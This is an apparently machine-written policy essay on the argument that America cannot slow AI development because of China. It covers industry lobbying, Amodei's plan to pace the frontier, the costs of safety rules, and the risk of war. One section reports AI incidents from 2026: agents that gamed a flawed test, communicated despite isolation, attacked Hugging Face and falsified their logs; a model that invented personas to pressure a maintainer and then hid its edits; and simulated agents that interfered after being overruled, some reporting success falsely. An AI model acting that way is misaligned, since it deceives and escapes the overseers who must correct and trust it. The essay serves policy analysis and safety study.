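Some opponents of a slowdown argue that an American lead makes AI safer. According to Transformer, Bessent wrote in a social media post in spring 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Leamer likewise warned that if America stopped building data centers, Beijing would write the rules the world followed.

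One argument against slowing down is that developers in other countries build on whichever models are good and available, and so inherit the choices of the people who trained them. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks there are two ways to win: reach superintelligence first, or own the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. He argues that China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese Qwen models in six months. Amodei's plan calls for inspectors in the laboratories, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model. Since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, Leavy concludes that the plan would leave the open-weight market to China.

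He has found a real cost of the plan, but it comes from the rules on release, not the slower pace. A company could train its next model more slowly and still give away its current one. Bessent's version has a different gap, because a country needs its own safety standard before it can set the global one. Trump named no rules in September, so countries that copied the American example as it stood then would mostly copy voluntary measures. The argument works better for someone like Johnson, who wants both American leadership and independent auditors.

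### Whose interests the argument serves

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about China because it is good for business. *When the chips are down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to get what it wants from Washington. Transformer, which Hashim edits, published a companion article with much of the paper's evidence.

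Technology companies have cited competition with China for almost a decade when seeking government money or opposing regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate, which was questioning him after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI and Palantir cited China in calling for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts in the same period.

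The investor Marc Andreessen has made the broadest version of the argument. He holds that Chinese dominance is the greatest risk of AI. On that view, almost any rule that slows AI development looks dangerous, however much harm it prevents. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models before release. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favor the industry.

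The most damaging part of this evidence is the range of policies that companies have used China to justify. OpenAI's submission on the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips, argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic argued that America wins by keeping advanced chips from China. Since companies cite China in support of opposite policies, and each favors the policy that suits it, competition with China probably didn't determine their positions.

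*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked hostility between countries, and that senators then repeated the connection between American values and freely developed AI. Rendall and colleagues report Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

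All this is a good reason to discount what a company says about China when it offers no evidence, but it doesn't show that any premise of the objection is false. The number of advanced chips in China doesn't depend on whether Nvidia or a disinterested professor counts them, and Beijing might carry on through an American pause even if Altman made up his claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project. To refute the objection, critics need evidence about China itself. The companion article reports, for example, that the AI+ Initiative, the Chinese government's main plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

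Those calling for a slowdown have also been accused of self-interest. Bessent said that the laboratories had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for protection from liability, which was "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspected commercial motives behind the call to slow down. Among the critics, Transformer disclosed that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and has paid for research at institutes that shaped the export controls on China.

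By September 2026, the charge no longer applied to the whole industry. OpenAI had spent years warning Washington about China, but its chief executive was now asking for a slowdown, which Washington refused.

### Opponents of a halt and opponents of rules

The people who make the China objection differ a good deal in what they would allow.

| Who | What they reject | What they accept |
|---|---|---|
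| Trump | A slowdown and calls for more government control | Unspecified guardrails, and existing government powers |
| Johnson | A moratorium, government orders to slow down and an international agency | Independent auditors, transparency and voluntary slowing |
| Bessent | Shifting liability from the companies to the government | Voluntary slowing, and talks with China on testing and incidents |
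| Sacks | Federal rules that bind only American companies | An agreement among the companies not to build superintelligence |
| Andreessen | Safety regulation generally | No safety rule that he names |
| Leamer | Freezes on data centers and a patchwork of state rules | One federal framework that overrides conflicting state rules |
| Leavy | Amodei's inspections, release tests and power to withdraw models | Freely available American open-weight models |
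| Prasad and Welch | A pause in research | An exception if the danger becomes overwhelming |

Sacks's entry is based partly on an older remark from January 2025, when he praised Trump for revoking President Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, a requirement that would have delayed them very little.

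Johnson's position is the easiest to reconcile with new legislation. The auditors he asked for resemble those in the federal audit bill, so he could vote for a similar bill and still oppose a moratorium because of China. Andreessen's position rules out supporting such a bill, but it also commits him to the weakest form of the argument, in which even a rule that delays AI development by a few days could make the United States lose the race.

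## Slowing down while ahead

Anthropic's leaders accept more of the China objection than most people who want AI to slow down. In a February 2025 interview with *ChinaTalk* (Schneider 2025), Dario Amodei called the claim that China would jump ahead of a slower America "absolutely correct". He proposed building a lead first and then using some of it. If export controls put the United States two years ahead, he said, it might use six months of that to make sure its own systems were safe and still be a year and a half ahead. He added that the plan might prove futile.

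He wanted the lead because he doubted that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI well and thought a close contest would push everyone to hurry. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar case to the House of Representatives that June, asking for stronger export controls and more federal testing of AI models. Outside the company, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of a report by the think tank IFP, proposed extending the American lead to allow more time to manage the risks and to gain leverage in negotiations.

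### Amodei's three steps

In January 2026 Amodei took a harder line than he had in that interview. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026), he thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, not because of anything China had done. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, since milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

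His plan starts with each frontier company giving a team from an independent organization such as METR roughly the access that employees have. These evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its models are aligned by examining both how the company trains them and the finished models. The idea comes from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its competitors did, and has since begun working with evaluators. The evaluators let a company that promises to go slower prove that it has, though their presence doesn't slow anything down by itself.

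Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei doesn't insist on this order.

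Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that supervisors influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such power over Anthropic. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut, which went ahead in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei at least partly addressed the first objection. He asked for a law that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

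The value of slowing down also depends on how much researchers can learn in the extra time. Amodei compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. If he is right, a month of delay is more useful the closer models are to being dangerous. A country with a limited lead should then save most of it for late in development, although nobody can be sure when that is.

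### How much slowing the lead allows

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that any slowdown in democracies should be "limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If democracies slow by more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided disaster, he fears they could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

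He wants to raise that ceiling with the crackdown on chip sales and distillation, a ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China, and better security at the AI companies. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted his forecast that such measures could widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years" in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), its version of a report in China's Global Times.

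Combining an American slowdown with chip controls and better security preserves more of the lead than slowing down alone. In a simplified example, the United States starts nine months ahead, measured in progress at full speed. If American laboratories work at half speed for a year while China continues at full speed, they gain six months of extra time for safety research, but their lead shrinks to three months. If those measures hold China to three quarters of full speed, the Americans gain the same extra time and keep a six-month lead.

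Without help of this kind, the American lead is too short for the slowdown Amodei would like, by his own figures. He hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. In his November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An extra year would use up all of that lead even at the top of the range. To slow down for longer without losing its lead, the United States must either slow China down or persuade it to slow down too.

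### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes the kind of lead the company has in mind. Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and imagines two scenarios for that year.

In the paper's preferred scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls and made American models much harder to distill. American models in this scenario are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away, so China doesn't get the abilities that American laboratories release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI and repair their software before Chinese hackers have equally good tools.

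In the other version, smuggled chips, data centers outside China and distillation have kept Chinese models only a few months behind American ones. China's economy and army have adopted AI faster than America's. Chinese companies have also won customers in poorer countries with cheap, good-enough models. China can therefore gain the advantage here without ever having the best model.

The lead in the first scenario doesn't exist yet. In May, Anthropic thought that American models were at least several months ahead, and it said the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted soon. Securing that lead depends in large part on Congress. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese developers from using restricted chips remotely in foreign data centers, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

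Anthropic argued that a longer lead would also make AI safer. In a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The claim about governments fits what happened in Washington in September. The claim about companies is weaker, because American companies also race one another and, by Amodei's account, are rarely more than a few months apart. A two-year lead over China would not relieve that pressure, so his plan also needs the companies to coordinate.

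The paper makes three recommendations: close the loopholes in the chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. None of them would slow an American laboratory. So in May the company was asking policymakers to lengthen the lead, and the proposal to use part of that lead came in September.

### What safety rules would cost

Testing and disclosure rules would use up hardly any of the lead, by the estimate of Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he looked at the two best-known state bills of 2025 and a proposal for a federal one. These would require the biggest companies to do the following:

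- publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow
- protect whistleblowers
- test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties
- report dangerous results to the government

His estimate of 1% to 2% refers to the cost of training, not to speed. If the United States could train a model ten times larger than China's best before such laws, it could train one about 9.8 times larger afterward, shortening its lead by only a few days.

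Alexander thinks such rules could even help the United States against China. California's law requires companies to explain how they protect unreleased models, and the same protection works against Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. A small rule might also prevent an accident that would frighten the government into imposing much harsher rules. Nobody has measured these benefits, but the rules' drawbacks are so small that the benefits wouldn't have to be large to outweigh them.

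Some of Amodei's November proposals would place a light burden on AI companies, and others a much heavier one. Risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators resemble the rules whose costs Alexander estimated. But Amodei also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. He favored blocking models whose capabilities had passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

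Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. He expects it to delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. If China did not slow at all, a two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of a lead of 6 to 12 months, a serious loss but one the United States could bear.

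### The slowdowns of 2026

Several interruptions in 2026 give some idea of what happens when an American company stops for a while.

| What stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | June 12 to July 1 | 19 days |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results | Announced August 18 | Two weeks |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days |
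| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, the large first stage of its training | November to January | At least six weeks |

The government caused only the first. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal, and the government lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards. OpenAI explained in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had stopped in September because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. By then, its frontier training ran without a live internet connection. Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

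Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer gained from the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models. The most suggestive event is the Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3, about two weeks after the models returned. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described Moonshot as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. But training such a model takes months, so Moonshot had almost certainly done most of the work before June 12. Anthropic's research also continued while the models were off the market, and if anything, their absence may have left Chinese developers with less to copy. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought in late November that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because distillation had become harder, though he offered no measurements.

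These episodes test the China objection only weakly because they were short and each stop in training involved a single company. While OpenAI paused, its American competitors could keep working, so the pause hardly threatened the national lead. The episodes do show that a company can stop and start again, which some opponents of a slowdown doubt.

The delay at Anthropic may also have slowed progress less than its length suggests. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but Lifland estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company's other research continues. Another commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs. If Lifland is right, the delay helps China very little and gains the world very little time. Its main value would then be the security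 work Anthropic finishes before training begins.

### Whether the United States can spend its lead and keep it

People who want to race object that slowing down uses up a country's lead, and they are right that it does. Leavy called slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage".

Amodei argues that the United States can add months to its lead even as it uses some up by slowing down. He asks for three bills to tighten the chip controls: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of restraining China. *America First* speculated that slower American progress means slower Chinese progress, in which case a month's delay might shrink the lead by less than a month.

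This answer works in principle, but a slowdown could start long before tighter controls took effect. A company can slow down at once, while the controls need votes in Congress and years of enforcement, and China can keep using the chips it already has. Until the controls took effect, the United States would be shrinking a lead of a year at most. It would also have to know how long that lead was. If it is only two or three months, as some estimates suggest, even a modest slowdown could eliminate it before anyone noticed. The racers' objection is therefore strong against slowing down first and hoping for better controls later, but much weaker against a short delay now or a longer one once the controls have worked.

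Lifland also thinks the lead is too short, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will require slowing down for many years, longer than any American lead could cover. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume development only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

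Much of their disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. A lead of 12 to 24 months could give researchers enough time if they need another year to learn how to align much more capable systems, but if they need ten years, even Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028 would leave them far short.

### Whether the plan feeds the race

Opponents of racing object that a plan that begins by widening America's lead is still a plan for a race. Bauschard worries that the overwhelming advantage he thinks Amodei wants could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

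Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he seems to assume that AI will obey whichever government owns it. This criticism is not quite fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes allows for both outcomes. In it, Chinese projects risk losing control of their AI, and become a military threat if they keep control.

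Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator in China, raised a more practical objection, telling the Global Times that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while calling for restrictions to hold it back, according to Sputnik. Shultz likewise thinks such talk inflames relations with the country whose help matters most. Anthropic argued in its May paper that talks on safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. There is little evidence so far. The White House's plan for an AI incident hotline with China suggests that the chip controls don't rule out all cooperation, but a hotline requires far less of China than slowing down would.

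Amodei believes that Anthropic can do more to move other companies toward safer practices if it is ahead, but he conceded in his second essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replied that this means racing to superintelligence to set a good example. He thinks the example doesn't justify the race, especially since a company in second place can set one too.

The answer to this complaint depends largely on whether American companies use the time they gain. Amodei's ceiling limits how much they can slow down but doesn't require them to slow down at all. If the controls produced a two-year lead and the laboratories kept working at full speed, the critics would be right. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models' capabilities. Lifland estimates that continuing this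 through the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

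## The claim that a misaligned AI is dangerous whoever builds it

In his plan, Amodei assumes that an American lead is worth protecting. Some critics of racing doubt this, because a misaligned system would be no safer if Americans owned it. In their view, people who warn that China will build advanced AI first are overlooking this larger danger.

### What a race to superintelligence assumes

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. It accepts supporters' case for a race and examines what else follows from it. Racing already had some official support. In November 2024, a commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

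Anyone who wants a race to build superintelligence has to assume that it would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. That would require a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual gain, and some way around nuclear deterrence. They also have to assume that governments understand this and act rationally to survive, because a government that saw nothing special in superintelligence would have no reason to hurry.

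These assumptions make losing control worse and more likely. A system that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. The leap to such a system would have to be fast, probably because AI had taken over AI research, and methods that control today's systems may fail on much stronger ones before anyone can invent replacements. Competition leaves less time to invent them and draws researchers away from safety. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, calculate that even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of AI development into a year. They expect loss of control by default if people let AI run its own research at full speed.

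Katzke and Futerman also question whether an American victory would protect liberal democracy, which is why advocates want one. A system that could dominate other countries would give the few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a security agency, the same advantage over other Americans, and would make a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because it requires secrecy and leaves no time for public debate. This danger exists even if the AI obeys perfectly. It narrows but does not remove the difference between an American and a Chinese victory, and Katzke and Futerman would still rather see a democratic United States dominate than China or Russia.

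The argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. Sacks describes a race for customers, and Prasad and Welch describe a race without a finish line. Neither view depends on a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* allows for this by treating a general technological lead as a separate goal that the United States can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

The paper also gives an example in which racing is rational. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it, and sees a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington holds back. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10% risk of disaster and waiting a 20% risk, so a government concerned with its own survival builds. Waiting would become the safer choice if the chance of a Chinese superintelligence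 fell below 10%. Katzke and Futerman expect that an agreement would bring it that low, since on their assumptions both governments would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

### How a sprint could provoke an attack

A country that races to build superintelligence may face a war before it has a system it could lose control of. If China expected an American system to neutralize its nuclear weapons, it would have a reason to strike first. It might judge a limited attack on data centers or chip factories less dangerous than waiting. In one war game about such a race, players regularly ended up in direct military conflict after falling behind.

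Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its project, although enormous data centers are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, which would mean a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem either. It could stop Chinese spies from stealing American models and erasing the lead, but then force would be China's remaining way to stop the project.

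Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage already restrains both countries. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that feared a rival's project could start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centers or their power plants with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. Burying the data centers would add years of construction and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. The United States seriously considered a similar attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear program.

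If sabotage is this easy, both an American sprint and a Chinese one would probably fail. The United States could therefore slow down and threaten to disable a Chinese project instead of trying to outrun it. The threat would depend more on American spies and cyberweapons than on having the best model, though a model that is very good at hacking would help. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armies want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

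Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that an attack is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a country determined to continue its project, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and an obvious and very rapid increase in AI capability might frighten a government just as much.

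They also worry about less deliberate routes to war. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis over Taiwan expecting to win. A country falling behind might let computers decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was partly meant to do.

Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a false belief that the United States was about to dominate could be enough, even if China had misjudged American intentions or the technology itself. They doubt that private ownership of the laboratories would reassure Beijing. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

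Their remedy is for the United States to show convincingly that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which is unrelated to the pace of research. This is hard because presidents change, and a promise that binds today's government may do little to restrain a later one with overwhelming power. But China would probably be unsure whether dominance was possible, so even partial reassurance might keep it from attacking.

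If reassurance works, the United States could reduce the risk of war without giving up any of its lead. Slowing down would also make an American project less frightening to China, but it could leave an American president watching China approach superintelligence, with the same reasons to attack that Chinese leaders have now.

### Whether dropping safety rules buys security

Few politicians propose a crash program, but many want to avoid regulating AI companies so that the companies can move faster. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri tests this policy by its own standard of national security, asking whether it would make a country safer.

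He doubts that the extra speed would produce a lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He sees little sense in giving up permanent safeguards for an advantage that lasts months. Opponents of a slowdown see such a short lead as a reason not to slow down.

Abiri also argues that good rules help companies innovate, because investors like certainty. He credits environmental standards with producing electric carmakers such as Tesla and China's BYD. This is the weakest part of his case, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. A carmaker has years to redesign an engine, so its experience is poor evidence of how rules would affect an AI laboratory that may be a few months ahead of its rivals.

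Abiri is more persuasive about the harm that unregulated AI could do at home. Models that American companies release without testing could help foreign governments spread propaganda in the near term, and could later help small groups make biological weapons. An American model that teaches someone to spread a disease is dangerous to Americans even if China is years behind. This supports testing models before release, which takes little time. The case for training the next models more slowly rests instead on Abiri's longest-term worry, that countries in a hurry will deploy AGI they cannot control.

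### Loss of control in the tests of July 2026

When Katzke and Futerman wrote, most of the argument about losing control of AI was theoretical. By the summer of 2026 there were incidents to examine, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by having each agent break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The three investigators, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

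Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the hacking. They then acted on the assumption that the scoring system would read their records and disqualify them, although as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments to find a way around the expected check. Some risked their own scores in experiments to gather information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

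The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they checked. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments.

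The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they were trying to seize power. But they worked together on a large scale, in ways their developer had not intended, and tried to hide it. The investigators' evidence is limited because they concentrated on a single week and relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long records.

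Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

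In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts so they would look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

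The circumstances make the incident less alarming than it sounds. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that the public versions have, so no agent had to escape from anything. A faulty instruction also made the task look impossible in some runs, but Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations the model often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

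Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four other cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. A search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. In those four cases, someone had connected the models to the internet by mistake after telling them they were in a simulation.

The incidents are good evidence that two leading American developers cannot yet rely on their models to respect limits, which undermines the idea that an AI system is safe because an American company built it. They are much weaker evidence that a future system would defeat every attempt to stop it. AISI shut down its runs within about an hour of the first alert, and all the incidents happened in hacking tests, where developers ask models to break into things.

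### Whether every builder faces the same danger

The argument is strongest if American and Chinese developers are equally likely to lose control. Its supporters can cite the simulations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). In one, twelve models each played a research agent at an AI company whose managers had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times per model and counted how often the model interfered without permission.

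| Model | Developer's country | Runs with unauthorized interference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 13 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 11 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | 8 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | United States | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 2 of 20 |

Most models told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid it in 11 runs, for example by disabling the experiment and reporting success. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they designed the scenario by searching for failures in a few particular models. Still, the two Chinese models' results fall in the middle of the American ones, so this test gives no reason to think that the country where a model is built makes it safer.

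A developer's precautions may matter more than how its models behave in a simulation. Amodei expects Chinese projects to take more risks than American ones. If he is right, an American slowdown that put China ahead would increase the danger from misaligned AI, so even someone who worries only about that danger has reason to care who reaches superintelligence first. None of the incident reports can show whether he is right, because they cover American models and don't describe how Chinese laboratories contain theirs.

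The argument is also weaker if a lead leaves time for safety work, as Amodei hopes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for racing in 2024. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that the US government would care enough about safety to use the time for it. They see little sign that the Trump administration does.

Who commands the AI matters most to people who think the danger of losing control of it is tiny. Expert opinion doesn't support much confidence in that view. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials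 in an AI race would accept a risk above 10% rather than fall behind.

### When American restraint lowers the total danger

Even if the danger is large and the same for everyone, it doesn't follow that the United States should slow down alone. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China, and whichever country builds superintelligence first has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops and China continues at the same speed, the world still faces a 10% chance of disaster, but a year later and from a Chinese laboratory. If Chinese developers were less careful and had a 20% chance of losing control, the American decision would double the risk.

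American restraint could still help without an agreement. If both countries would otherwise build their own systems, and the first did not prevent the second, the world would run the 10% risk twice, with a 19% chance of at least one disaster. Removing the American project would cut that chance almost in half. Chinese developers might also take more care if they no longer felt pressed by American ones, although a shrinking gap could just as well encourage them to hurry. There are also more than two possible builders. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many projects, the outcome for everyone may depend on the least cautious developer.

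The extra year would help most if researchers used it to find better ways of controlling AI and shared them. If they learned nothing useful, an American halt would only postpone the danger. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. A method for aligning AI could likewise reduce the danger in Chinese laboratories without a treaty, if it did not make their models much slower or more expensive to build.

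## How far ahead the United States is, and China's shortage of chips

The further ahead American developers are, the longer they could spend on safety research before China overtook them. Anyone deciding on a slowdown needs to know the catch-up time, which is how long Chinese developers would need to draw level if American developers stopped today. People usually cite the raw lead instead, which is how long ago American developers had the capability that Chinese developers have now. If the raw lead were six months, the catch-up time might be a year if Chinese developers had few chips, or only three months if they could copy the American work.

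### Months between the models

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score and tracks how long Chinese models take to reach each new American score. By its score, American companies have built every leading model since 2023. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates models, has its own combined measure. In April 2026 it applied this measure to DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had assessed by then, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

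Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. *How far behind are open models?* uses about 110 results from 17 tests, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate for hacking skills. Since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, these comparisons are a rough guide to China's position.

| Models compared | Measured by | Gap |
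|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American, since 2023 | Epoch AI, combined score | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | CAISI, combined score | About 8 months |
| Open and closed, since January 2026 | Epoch AI, combined score | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed | *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Open and closed | *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
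| Open and closed, hacking only | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

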